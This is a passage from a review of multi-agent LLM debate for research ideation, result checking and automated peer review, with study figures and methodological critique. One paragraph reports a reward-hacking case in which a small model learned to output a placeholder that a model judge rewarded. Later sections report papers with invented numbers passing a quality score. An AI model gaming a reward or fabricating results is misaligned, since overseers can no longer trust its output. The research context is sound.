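The scoring scheme may have favored the full system, though. Oh and colleagues designed a measure called Integrative Hypothesis Quality for this study, and the system's largest advantage was in combining perspectives. The system was instructed to use evidence from both debaters in its final proposal, which the measure rewards. A laboratory follow-up suggested that the system could help researchers find practical bottlenecks, which is a narrower use than choosing the best hypothesis.

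In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested dialogues in which one agent proposed research ideas, another criticised them, and the first revised them. More agents, longer exchanges and more varied personas each made the ideas more diverse. Variety among the critics in particular made the final proposals more feasible. A developer adding agents might therefore choose critics with different expertise. A manufacturing critic and a statistics critic will probably object to different things, while two similar critics may repeat each other. Diverse ideas are useful before a selection step only if the system can then recognise the good ones.

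### Debate as a training signal

Salimi and colleagues use debate to train the model that writes the ideas, so that it doesn't need to debate when someone uses it. The training works as follows:

1. The researchers take a paper accepted at a machine-learning conference and extract the question it addressed, leaving out the solution.
2. A small model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, writes eight ideas for answering that question.
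3. Two Analyst agents compare each idea with the paper's abstract and challenge each other's conclusions.
4. An Evaluator agent reads their exchange and gives a reward of 1 if the idea matches the paper's core method, or 0 if it doesn't.
5. Training makes the model more likely to write ideas like those that earned a reward.

The judges only have to recognise whether an idea resembles the method in an accepted paper. Salimi and colleagues consider this easier for language models than guessing whether an idea is original or will work. A Co-Scientist match has no accepted paper to compare ideas against.

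Even this task could be gamed. During development, the small model learned to write the placeholder "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge could see both the question and the paper's abstract, so while reasoning it filled in the missing idea itself, compared that idea with the abstract and awarded a 1. One such mistake does little harm, but training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so the model could learn to write only placeholders.

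For this reason, Salimi and colleagues cared most about precision, which is the share of rewarded ideas that really matched. Recall is the share of real matches that earned a reward. Seven experts labelled 177 combinations of question, abstract and generated idea, and the researchers ran each judge on them five times. The results for three of the six approaches were:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
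|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one call | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Several stages imitating peer review | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Two Analysts and an Evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

By these figures, roughly 55 of the 177 ideas were real matches. In a typical run, the single call would have rewarded about 27 of them, plus five ideas that didn't match. The panel would have rewarded only 16 or 17 ideas, all real matches. It avoided about five false rewards but missed about ten more real matches than the single call, so its overall accuracy is lower.

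Missing some matches to avoid false rewards may be a good trade in training, because a missed match slows learning, whereas a false reward can teach the model to exploit the scoring. It could be a bad trade when choosing which hypotheses to test, since the panel rejected seven out of ten ideas that the experts accepted.

The comparison doesn't show that debate is the best way to make a judge strict. A developer could also call a single judge several times and give a reward only when every verdict is positive. None of the six approaches in the main comparison did this.

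The perfect precision is also based on only 17 acceptances, so the judge's true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 16%, about the same as the single call's measured rate. Salimi and colleagues tried more than 50 prompting strategies and compared 13 arrangements of agents on the same 177 examples, then chose the winner, so some of its advantage may disappear on new examples.

Their experiments with the agents' roles are still informative. The original panel had a Moderator to keep the discussion on method, an Analyst to break the idea and the abstract into parts, a Critic to challenge the Analyst, and an Evaluator to decide. When the researchers removed the Analyst, the other agents could still argue but had no careful breakdown of the two methods to discuss, and precision fell to 0.780, lower than with a single call and no debate.

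The other arrangements gave these results:

| Panel | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original without the Evaluator | 1.000 | 0.033 |
| Original without the Moderator | 0.977 | 0.205 |
| Original without the Critic | 0.897 | 0.322 |
| Original with an extra Analyst and Critic | 0.924 | 0.200 |
| Three Analysts and an Evaluator | 0.962 | 0.372 |

Without an Evaluator, the panel rejected almost everything, including nearly all the good ideas. Removing the Critic had a smaller effect, and Salimi and colleagues eventually replaced it with a second Analyst. The two Analysts did the same analysis and could correct each other, though neither had a standing instruction to object. In one exchange, the first recommended rejecting an idea because it left out details from the abstract, but reversed its position after the second argued that those details concerned the application rather than the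 core method.

Panels with one Analyst had a precision of 0.906, compared with 1.000 for panels with two. This comparison is the closest these results come to measuring the effect of exchange between Analysts. But precision fell to 0.962 with three Analysts and returned to 1.000 with four and six, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise.

To test the training, Salimi and colleagues collected 30 open questions from PhD candidates and had experts score anonymous ideas from several systems, with five as the top score. After training, the model scored higher for novelty (3.43, up from 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38, up from 2.93), but slightly lower for feasibility (3.13, down from 3.29).

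The trained model also wrote ten ideas for each question and selected one for its novelty, which could account for some of the gain in novelty. The experts did not see ideas from a model trained with the single-call judge, so the scores support the training method as a whole but do not show whether a debating panel improved it.

### What experts think of the hypotheses

Experts also compared Co-Scientist's output with that of single models. They ranked results from four systems on 11 research goals, and Co-Scientist's mean rank was 2.36, where 1 is best. If the experts had no preference, each system would average 2.5.

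The difference is tiny. If each goal received one ranking, Co-Scientist's ranks add up to 26, compared with the 27.5 expected if the experts had no preference. With only 11 goals, chance would typically shift the mean rank by about 0.34, more than twice the difference that the study found. The experts also rated Co-Scientist's ideas as fairly novel (3.64 out of 5) but were lukewarm about their impact (3.09).

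A system can gain more than that without any debate. *Ideation Arena* (2026) had human experts choose between pairs of AI-written research ideas and calculated Elo ratings from their choices. A workflow called AI-Researcher rated 177 points higher than DeepSeek V3.2, the model it runs on. By the Elo formula, experts should prefer the workflow's idea about 73% of the time. Its rating put it in the top group, alongside GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus.

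The version of AI-Researcher in that study kept three features, none of which requires debate: it proposed several directions, chose among them, and wrote up its choice in a structured form. If a debate system beats a plain model that generates only one idea, the advantage may come from having more ideas to choose from. A fairer comparison would have the same model generate as many ideas and choose one without debate.

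Expert approval of a proposal also may not hold up once someone carries it out. When Si and colleagues had researchers do this, scores for the AI ideas fell by more than those for the human ideas on effectiveness, novelty, excitement and overall quality. Reviewers of a proposal may see a clever method and a large expected improvement, but once the work is done, they can also see weak baselines, missing experiments and disappointing results.

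Relying on expert scores given before execution is a particular concern for debate at the proposal stage. Debaters can make a method sound more convincing by adding a reason for each step and an answer to each objection, or they can remove a flaw that would have made the project fail. Both changes are likely to raise the score, but only removing the flaw helps when the experiment runs.

### Laboratory results

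Gottweis and colleagues went beyond ratings in three biomedical projects. In each, people as well as Co-Scientist influenced which hypothesis counted as a success.

The first project was the search for existing drugs that might treat leukaemia. Three of the five drugs the team chose to test were active against leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Of three further candidates that were new for this disease, one, KIRA6, was active.

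The three successes out of five are hard to interpret because the experts had already narrowed 30 drugs to five, and there is no figure for how well they would have done with a different list. A drug can also kill cancer cells in a dish but fail in patients, for example because the dose it needs is toxic or it never reaches the cancer. The results do at least show that the shortlist contained drugs worth investigating. The one success in three for the new candidates is even harder to interpret, since one more hit or miss would change the rate to two in three or zero.

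In the second project, Co-Scientist proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. The team tested drugs for three targets that help control which genes are active. Drugs for two of them reduced signs of fibrosis in small clusters of human liver cells grown to behave like the organ. As in the leukaemia project, researchers chose which proposals to test in the laboratory.

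The third project concerned pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside particles resembling phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Scientists wanted to know how nearly identical pieces had reached many different species. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had found an answer but not yet published it. The DNA makes its own protein shell and uses tails from different phages. A phage's tail determines which bacteria it can enter, so changing tails lets the DNA reach new hosts.

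Co-Scientist received the question and some background, without the unpublished result, and ranked the same explanation first. The laboratory work was already complete, so this tested whether the system could reach a known answer. The test's advantage over most others of this kind was that the final result could not have been in the model's training data.

However, *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that much of the answer had already been published. A 2023 paper by Penadés's group had described how the DNA takes tails from phages, and the team had given that paper to Co-Scientist. At the time, the researchers thought the DNA could use only tails from phages infecting the same cell. They later found it could also pick up tails outside the cell, which made the wider spread possible. Penadés replied that the parts of the answer had been published separately and that the system had put them together.

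In the same article, Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, raised a similar objection to the liver project, saying that the drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis.

Penadés's reply is a reasonable defence of Co-Scientist as a research assistant. Scientists often make progress by connecting published findings, and the human team had the same findings without seeing the connection at first. But his reply also makes the result weaker evidence for debate. The decisive step may have been supplying the 2023 paper, or the model may have ignored a limit the researchers had assumed. A single model with the same paper might have given the same answer, and Gottweis and colleagues did not report that comparison for the laboratory projects.

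### A drug candidate found without debate

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, has no debate stage but has also found a promising drug. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Robin searched the literature, proposed ten possible disease mechanisms and recommended one to target. Cells at the back of the eye normally clear away waste by swallowing it, and Robin suggested looking for a drug that helps them do so.

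It then proposed 30 existing drugs and wrote a report on each. A model judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared the reports in pairs, considering the scientific reasoning, the drug's properties and the quality of the supporting studies. The system fitted a strength score *s* to each drug so that the probability of A beating B was

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

This is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which is closely related to Elo. It fits the scores to all the verdicts at once, so the order of the matches doesn't affect the ranking. With 30 drugs there are 435 possible pairs, and Robin compared 300 chosen at random.

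Ghareeb and colleagues improved the judge by using expert feedback instead of adding a debate. They asked experts to compare some of Robin's proposals, then gave those choices to another model, which wrote the judge's instructions. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten proposals were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice as many as expected by chance. The judge was also more consistent than the experts, though consistency alone doesn't show that its choices were right. When the researchers repeated a comparison, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time and the experts did so 61% of the time.

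The team tested the top five candidates. One was Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK. An earlier study had linked the drug to better waste removal in these cells. Robin analyzed the results and proposed further drugs, and the team tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. According to Ghareeb and colleagues, nobody had proposed it for dry macular degeneration.

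The size of the effect depended heavily on who analysed the data. Robin's data-analysis agent found that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Results therefore need checking even after a laboratory test. Robin's candidate treatments would still need further preclinical tests and clinical trials (Nature Asia, 2026).

Robin and Co-Scientist worked on different diseases with different models, so their results can't show which ranking method is better. Robin does show that a system can find a laboratory hit with literature searches, a tuned judge and feedback from experiments. Co-Scientist also searches the literature, makes pairwise comparisons and relies on expert selection, so its hits could have come from those parts.

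A direct test would rank one list of candidates twice, once with debate and once with the same judge giving simple verdicts. The laboratory would then test the leading candidates from both rankings without knowing which method had chosen them. If 60% of the drugs chosen with debate worked and 40% of those chosen with simple verdicts did, a conventional trial would need nearly 100 drugs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

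## How do agents debate experimental results, and are the conclusions more reliable?

After an experiment has run, agents can often settle an objection by checking the measurements, code and logs. That should make debate more useful at this stage than when agents are choosing hypotheses. Most studies test whether debate helps by scoring the finished paper, but the score reflects both how sound the conclusions are and how well they are presented. A few studies instead plant known errors in papers and count how many the reviewers find.

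### AutoResearchClaw's result panel

AutoResearchClaw holds its second debate after an experiment finishes. An Optimist points out the strongest findings. A Skeptic questions whether they are statistically significant and looks for other explanations. A Methodologist checks whether someone else could reproduce the work and whether there is data leakage, which happens when information from the test data gets into training. Before the system starts writing the paper, a synthesiser separates the claims the results support from those they don't.

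Suppose the system has trained a new image classifier and an old one three times each, with a different random seed each time, and compared their accuracy.

| Seed | Old classifier | New classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 86% | +4 |
| 2 | 83% | 84% | +1 |
| 3 | 81% | 82% | +1 |
| Mean | 82% | 84% | +2 |

The Optimist should point out that the new classifier won with every seed and gained two points on average.

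The Skeptic should reply that most of the gain comes from one seed. The three differences have a standard deviation of 1.73 points, so the standard error of their mean is 1.73/√3, or 1 point. With only three differences, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, from −2.3 to +6.3 points, so the new classifier could be worse than the old one. The Skeptic should also ask whether the system spent longer tuning the new classifier, because extra tuning alone could explain the gain.

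The Methodologist should read the code, which might show that the system used the test images to choose the new classifier's settings, or that some images are in both the training and test sets.

If the code is clean, the synthesiser might write that the new classifier scored higher in all three runs but that the evidence doesn't yet show it is more accurate in general. The system could then run more seeds. If the mean and spread stayed the same over ten, the interval would narrow to about 0.8 to 3.2 points, which would support the claim that the new classifier is more accurate. More seeds would not fix data leakage, because leakage could inflate the new classifier's score in every run.

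A short script could calculate the confidence interval without a debate. The panel should be more useful for raising problems that nobody wrote a script to check, such as unequal tuning.

After the debate, the system can adjust the experiment and try again up to ten times, with a new debate each time. Repeated attempts make a false positive more likely. If each of ten independent attempts had a 5% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A Skeptic therefore needs the number of earlier attempts to assess the current one.

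Liu and colleagues change the roles for some fields. In particle physics, the panel consists of a Model-Builder, a Phenomenologist and an Experimentalist, who have to compare their verdicts with published experimental limits.

The quality of a debate about results also depends on what the agents can see. *CMIP-Forge* (2026) describes a system for analysing climate data in which the agent that did the analysis must send two reviewers its reasoning, complete code, figures and statistics from the run, such as the minimum, mean and maximum values. The statistics can expose errors that don't stop the code from running. For example, a program that confuses kelvin with Celsius might still draw a plausible map, but a mean surface temperature of 288 °C would reveal the mistake. In the reported cases, one reviewer ran on Claude Opus and the other on GPT. If the reviewers find a valid problem, the agent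 corrects its work and resubmits it until they approve.

### Running the system without debate

Liu and colleagues used an ablation on ten machine-learning topics to measure how much debate contributed. They ran each version of the system three times on every topic, without human help, and kept the paper with the best score out of 10. A score of at least 5 counted as an acceptance.

| Version | Papers completed | Mean quality | Papers accepted |
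|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 5.62 | 3 of 10 |
| Without debate | 10 of 10 | 4.25 | 1 of 10 |
| Without automatic repair of failed experiments | 6 of 10 | 4.83 | 1 of 6 |
| Without debate or repair | 4 of 10 | 3.47 | 0 of 4 |

Removing debate lowered the mean score by 1.37 points, the largest drop from removing any single part. Liu and colleagues report p = 0.003 for this drop but don't say which test they used. If the test was appropriate, the drop is unlikely to be chance. The number of accepted papers differed by only two, which could easily be chance.

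The ablation removed the hypothesis panel and the result panel together. Liu and colleagues credit both, saying that the Pragmatist filters out infeasible hypotheses and the Skeptic examines weak findings. But the whole gain could have come from better hypotheses, in which case the result panel would have added nothing. Removing one panel at a time would show how much each contributes.

Liu and colleagues also do not say who or what assigned the quality scores in the ablation, so it is unclear what the scores measure. In a case study on one of the same topics, the scores came from the system's own quality check. If the ablation used that check too, it shows that debate helps the system write papers to which the system itself gives high scores.

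The ablation also shows that the score can reward a paper with invented results, a stronger reason for caution. When Liu and colleagues removed the check that compares a paper's numbers with the experiment's records, acceptances rose from three to five, but a manual audit found that three of the five papers contained numbers no experiment had produced. The audit found no invented numbers in the selected papers from the full system or the version without debate, so debate made no difference on that measure.

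Keeping the best of three runs complicates the comparison further. The best of three scores tends to be higher when the scores vary more, even if the average is the same, so debate might have helped partly by making the papers more varied. Extra attempts also seem to matter about as much as debate. In single runs on the same topics, the full system averaged 4.03 over the eight papers it completed, 1.59 points below its best-of-three average. That gap is only a rough guide, because Liu and colleagues warn against comparing the two experiments directly.

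Liu and colleagues didn't run an equal-compute comparison either. Each debate needs at least four model calls, one for each of the three agents and one for the synthesiser. A fairer test would give the version without debate the same number of calls, for example by having one agent check the results several times. They did compare panels of two, three and five agents, but judged them by the diversity of their hypotheses, which doesn't show how many agents a panel needs to catch a mistake in the results.

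They also argue that debate and repair reinforce each other. The number of completed papers fits this claim, since removing debate didn't reduce it when repair was available but reduced it by two when repair wasn't. The quality scores don't fit, because removing both parts lowered the mean by 2.15 points, almost exactly the sum of the separate drops of 1.37 and 0.79.

### Scores for interpreting results

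Liu and colleagues also compared AutoResearchClaw with two other systems on ARC-Bench, their own set of 25 machine-learning topics. Two model judges separately graded the code, the experiment's output and the written analysis. If their scores on an item differed by more than 0.20, it was graded again.

In the ablation, the result-analysis score measures reliability better than the quality score does, because it depends on whether the write-up gives a verdict on each hypothesis, supports each verdict with recorded numbers and states its limitations. A verdict that contradicts the data can score at most 0.3 out of 1 on that item.

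| System | Human help | Result analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw | Yes | 0.523 |
| AutoResearchClaw | No | 0.442 |
| AIDE-ML | No | 0.336 |
| AI Scientist v2 | No | 0.261 |

Liu and colleagues highlight AutoResearchClaw's 100.4% improvement over AI Scientist v2, but AutoResearchClaw had human help in that comparison. Without that help, it scored 69% higher. All the systems ran on the same model, so a stronger model can't explain this large difference. But AutoResearchClaw earned less than half of the available marks without human help, and just over half with it.

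Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to debate and the number check together, but they did not test the system on this benchmark with only the debate removed. Some of the advantage may come from repairing broken code, since AutoResearchClaw failed to produce valid results on only two topics, compared with six for AI Scientist v2. A failed experiment leaves little to analyse, and the rules cap the result-analysis score at 0.1 if time runs out before the system starts writing.

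### Checking claims against published papers

*Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) describes VerifyAgent, a system that uses a panel of agents with assigned roles to decide whether published research supports a hypothesis. The system searches for relevant papers and breaks the hypothesis and evidence into smaller claims. It marks each claim as supported, contested, refuted or unknown. For every supported claim, it should store a 120-character quotation from a paper's abstract so that a person can check the claim.

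An Advocate then looks for evidence that would move claims from unknown to supported. A Skeptic looks for contrary results, weak methods and claims that go further than their evidence. An Arbitrator reads both sides and updates the claims' statuses.

The Advocate and the Skeptic initially work without seeing each other's text, so their output is closer to two separate briefs than a conversation. If their claims are too similar, the system runs them again, showing each agent the other's claims and telling it to avoid them. Eze found that this arrangement produced less similar arguments than a debate in which both agents had the same prompt structure. But the system is designed to make the agents differ, so lower similarity doesn't show that either is more likely to be right.

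After each round, the system asks the user about unresolved claims and updates the list. It then calculates how much the list has changed:

ΔB = m / max(n_before, n_after)

Here *m* is the number of claims whose status changed or whose confidence moved by more than 0.10, and the two *n* values are the lengths of the list before and after the update. The system stops the debate if ΔB is below 0.10. For example, if one of 12 claims changes from contested to supported, ΔB is 1/12, or about 0.08, and the debate ends. If two change, ΔB is about 0.17 and the agents hold another round.

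The formula counts a change only if the wording of the claim stays exactly the same. If an update reworded all 12 claims and reversed every verdict, ΔB would be zero and the system would stop. New and deleted claims don't add to *m* either. Eze acknowledges that the rule can therefore understate how much has changed.

*BLUEmed* (2026) uses a simpler rule in debates about whether a clinical note contains an error. Two expert agents write separate arguments, one using WebMD and the other the Mayo Clinic's reference material. They hold a second round only if they disagree after the first, and a judge then decides. Skipping the second round saves compute on easy cases, but it also ends the debate early when both experts make the same mistake.

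Eze tested VerifyAgent on 40 hypotheses about language models, including whether they can correct themselves and whether debate helps them. All the agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. VerifyAgent marked 22.0% of claims as contested, compared with 15.4% for the debate with similar prompts and 20.1% for a single critic. Giving the debaters opposite jobs seems to bring out more disagreement, but a single critic brought out almost as much.

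An automatic audit classed 21.7% of VerifyAgent's claims as unsupported by their evidence, compared with 25.9% for the single critic. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.61). A separate classifier estimated how likely each quotation was to imply its claim, and the average was 0.34 for both systems. The average may be low partly because the quotations are short. An abstract can support a claim even when no 120-character piece of it does.

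The experiment provides little evidence about the stopping rule. No person took part, so the system received the reply "I don't have additional context" to every question. In 36 of the 40 runs, nothing on the list changed after that reply, and the debate ended after one round. The table compares the rule with fixed numbers of rounds. Eze defines a run as stopped too early if more than 30% of its claims were still unresolved.

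| Stopping rule | Mean model calls | Stopped too early |
|---|---|---|
| ΔB below 0.10 | 8.28 | 77.5% |
| Always one round | 8.00 | 87.5% |
| Always three rounds | 19.52 | 85.0% |

Three rounds of debate used more than twice as many calls as one round and left almost as many runs unresolved. More debate doesn't seem to resolve much when the agents have no new evidence.

None of these figures measures accuracy, because Eze did not have correct labels for the claims. A system that marked every claim as contested would score 100% on that measure but would be useless. Checking whether the Skeptic's objections were right would require comparing the Arbitrator's decisions with expert labels.

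### A roundtable of reviewers

In RoundtableReview, agents debate after the paper has been written. *Discuss More, Comment Less* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives six agents different roles, including academic expert, technical expert and strategic leader. They all run on the same model, GLM-5.2, but search different sources, such as recent papers, patents or code repositories.

The review works as follows:

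1. Each agent reads the paper independently and makes up to three comments.
2. The agents label one another's comments as agree, needs improvement or disagree, and justify any label other than agree.
3. The system discards a comment if at least three of the other five agents disagree with it.
4. The author of each remaining comment keeps, revises or withdraws it.
5. The agents vote on what is left, and a chair combines the approved comments into three to six recommendations.

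Each agent must disagree with at least three comments and can agree with at most five, which prevents the agents from approving everything. But they have to object to some comments even when all of them are correct, so the quota could remove good comments as well as bad ones.

The system also weights each vote, which is +1 or −1, by the agent's authority and by how relevant its role is to reviewing papers. The academic expert's vote is worth 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, while the technical expert's is worth 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A comment needs a total above zero to pass, and its author can't vote on it.

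Suppose the cross-domain researcher comments on a flaw in an experiment. The technical expert, the academic star and the industry manager vote to keep the comment, with a combined weight of 0.99 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 3.09. The academic expert and the strategic leader vote against it, with a combined weight of 1.8 + 1.35 = 3.15. The comment fails even though three of the five voters, including the technical expert, supported it.

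Zhou and colleagues tested the reviews on 40 paper-writing tasks. Two systems, ARIS and PaperOrchestra, wrote drafts from research ideas and experiment logs, then revised them using the reviews. Three model judges compared each draft with its revision. The table shows how often the judges preferred the revision for overall quality, with and without the discussion between reviewers.

| Writing system | Judge | With discussion | Without discussion |
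|---|---|---|---|
| ARIS | Claude Fable 5 | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ARIS | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| ARIS | Qwen 3.8 Max | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| PaperOrchestra | Claude Fable 5 | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| PaperOrchestra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| PaperOrchestra | Qwen 3.8 Max | 90.0% | 82.5% |

Discussion never lowered the figure, but it raised it by at most 7.5 percentage points, or three papers out of 40. When Zhou and colleagues compared the revised papers directly, judges more often preferred the version with discussion. Results for the papers' literature reviews were less consistent. With ARIS, GPT-5.6 Sol preferred the revision in 22.5% of cases with discussion and 52.5% without it.

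A single GLM-5.2 reviewer was also a strong competitor to the roundtable. Two of the three judges preferred the final ARIS papers revised with the single reviewer's comments, and the third was evenly split. For the PaperOrchestra papers, two of the three preferred those revised with the roundtable's comments. The single reviewer made about 15 to 18 comments per paper and the roundtable about four, so the roundtable may be more useful to an author with little time.

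Human raters were more favourable to the roundtable. On the ARIS papers, they preferred its version in 77.8% of comparisons and the single reviewer's in 11.1%. But there were only three raters and six papers, and the raters' agreement was barely better than chance (Fleiss' kappa was 0.087, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

A revision that judges prefer isn't necessarily more accurate. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the reviewer from AI Scientist v2 asked for more technical detail, and the writing system added a similarity threshold that changed the original method. A judge could easily prefer the more detailed version despite that change. The roundtable's comments on the same passage led to a more precise description without changing the method.

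### Planting errors in papers

Researchers can test a reviewer without relying on opinions about quality by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewer finds. Human reviewers don't set a high standard on this test. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 221 reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none.

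In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), Dycke and Gurevych developed a way to plant errors that break a paper's chain of reasoning. For example, an edit might change a conclusion so that it no longer follows from the results. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 of the altered papers, each with one planted error, to compare several automated reviewers. A reviewer got credit only if its list of weaknesses mentioned the error.

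| Reviewer | Model | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| AgentReview | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 15% |
| TreeReview | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 19% |
| AI Scientist v2 | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 21% |
| ProReviewer | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 27% |

AgentReview simulates a discussion among several reviewers, but it found fewer errors than AI Scientist v2, which doesn't use debate. The difference is only about seven papers and could be chance, and the systems differ in other ways. Still, these results give no sign that discussion helps reviewers notice faulty reasoning. The best result came from a much smaller Qwen model that the ProReviewer team had trained to investigate papers.

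Some of ProReviewer's failures were errors that it had noted in its working log but left out of the final review. In a panel of agents, a synthesiser or a vote could drop errors in the same way, so researchers should record which errors the individual agents found as well as which ones reached the final review.

Using several agents without debate can help when they bring in different information. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Their reviewer, Skepthical, has specialised agents that check equations with algebra software, check numbers by running code and read the cited papers. It merges their findings without a debate. The table compares Skepthical with single calls to GPT-5.5.

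| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, concise version of the detailed prompt | 68.9% | 76.1% |

In astrophysics, Skepthical did significantly better than GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt, but not in machine learning. With the concise prompt, GPT-5.5 was within two percentage points of Skepthical in both fields. Skepthical also had the advantage of more compute, since it made more calls and used models from three companies.

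Skepthical's clearest advantage was in finding misreported citations in astrophysics. It caught 46.7% of them, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Skepthical was required to download papers, whereas Claude Code, a general coding agent in the same test, could download them but never did. This requirement gave Skepthical no clear advantage in machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better.

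A reviewer can find more errors by criticising everything, so false alarms matter too. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran every reviewer on copies without planted errors. A panel of model judges, helped by code and algebra software, rated 2.8% of Skepthical's objections clearly false in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable for the leading systems overall.

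Different models also tend to find different errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times didn't find more errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Elazar, Tan and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern across eight subjects. The best system found 71.6% of planted errors, and six models together found 83.3%.

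The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. In one paper, for instance, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader should ask whether the researchers left out results that didn't fit. An agent that only looks for missing information might catch more omissions, though Litvak did not test that.

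Combining every system's findings also produces too much to read. The 11 systems in Litvak's main comparison made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, including duplicates, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. Agents could search separately and then debate which findings are real, but this would help only if the debate discarded false alarms without discarding too many reports of real errors.

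The best evidence that debate can do this comes from *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026), which tested agents on a simpler task, finding errors in data tables. A Generator agent flags suspicious cells, a Critic checks each one against the rest of the table, and the Generator then revises its list. In the results below, F1 combines precision and recall into one score.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tokens per table |
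|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.279 | 0.172 | 0.191 | 4,539 |
| Majority vote of three | 0.291 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 7,485 |
| Debate | 0.685 | 0.441 | 0.465 | 28,558 |

Debate more than doubled both precision and recall. It used almost four times as many tokens as the vote, so the comparison wasn't at equal compute, but a vote of five agents did no better than a vote of three. The separate agents tended to miss the same cells, and when only one of them found an error, the others outvoted it.

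The Critic's job here is easier than that of AutoResearchClaw's Skeptic because it can compare a suspicious value with others in the table, whereas the Skeptic may have to think of an explanation that appears nowhere in the results. Debate may therefore help most with errors that an agent can confirm from the data it has, such as a total that doesn't add up, and less with a missing control group.

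## Does debate do better than asking several agents and taking a vote?

Several agents can answer more accurately than one even if they never talk to each other. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right, and they make their mistakes independently. A majority vote among them is right 68% of the time. If the same agents debated and were also right 68% of the time, the debate would have added nothing over the vote, but it would still look better than a single agent.

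Comparing debate with a vote separates the effect of discussion from the effect of asking several agents. On questions with a fixed set of answers, debate mostly matches a vote or does worse, and it usually uses more compute. Debate works best when the agents run on different models or have learned to give some answers more weight than others.

### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers with the result after two, three or five rounds of debate. In the debates, either every agent read all the answers, each agent read only some of them, or a central agent combined them in every round. The table shows average accuracy, using the best debate setting for each model.

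| Model | One agent | Best debate setting | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote beat the best of nine debate settings, even though picking that setting after seeing the scores favours debate. The vote also takes less compute, because it uses only the answers that the agents write before the debate starts.

For Qwen, though, the vote's whole lead comes from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and the best debate setting scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, the vote still leads by 2.3 points without arithmetic. These results show that debate added nothing to a vote, but they don't show that it usually does harm.

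The arrangement with a central agent did worst, and with both models its average score was lower than a single agent's. Research systems may have the same problem because their synthesisers do a similar job, although a synthesiser usually writes once at the end and runs on a much stronger model.

Choi and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on two of the benchmarks. The vote scored 94.3% on grade-school maths and the best debate 94.0%, and on common-sense reasoning both scored 86.7%. With different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist, the smaller Qwen agents scored up to 84.2% on medical questions by debating and 82.4% by voting, one of the few results in debate's favour. On maths problems, the vote among personas scored 93.7% and debate 89.0%.

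### Why exchanging answers can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simplified model of debate. Each agent has a belief, which is a list of positive numbers with one number for each possible answer:

α = (α_1, α_2, …, α_K)

A larger number means that the agent leans more towards that answer. To respond, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1, with α as its parameters. It then draws an answer using those probabilities. The first draw represents the agent's uncertainty, and the second represents the randomness in how a language model generates text. Taking both together, the chance that the agent gives answer k is

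P(k) = α_k / (α_1 + α_2 + … + α_K)

In each round of debate, the agent counts how many agents gave each answer and adds those counts to its belief:

new α_k = old α_k + c_k

Suppose there are two possible answers, the first is correct, and each of five agents starts with the belief (3, 2). Each agent has a 3/5 = 0.6 chance of answering correctly, so on average three of the five do. Every agent reads all five answers, including its own, and adds them to its belief. On average, its new chance of being right is

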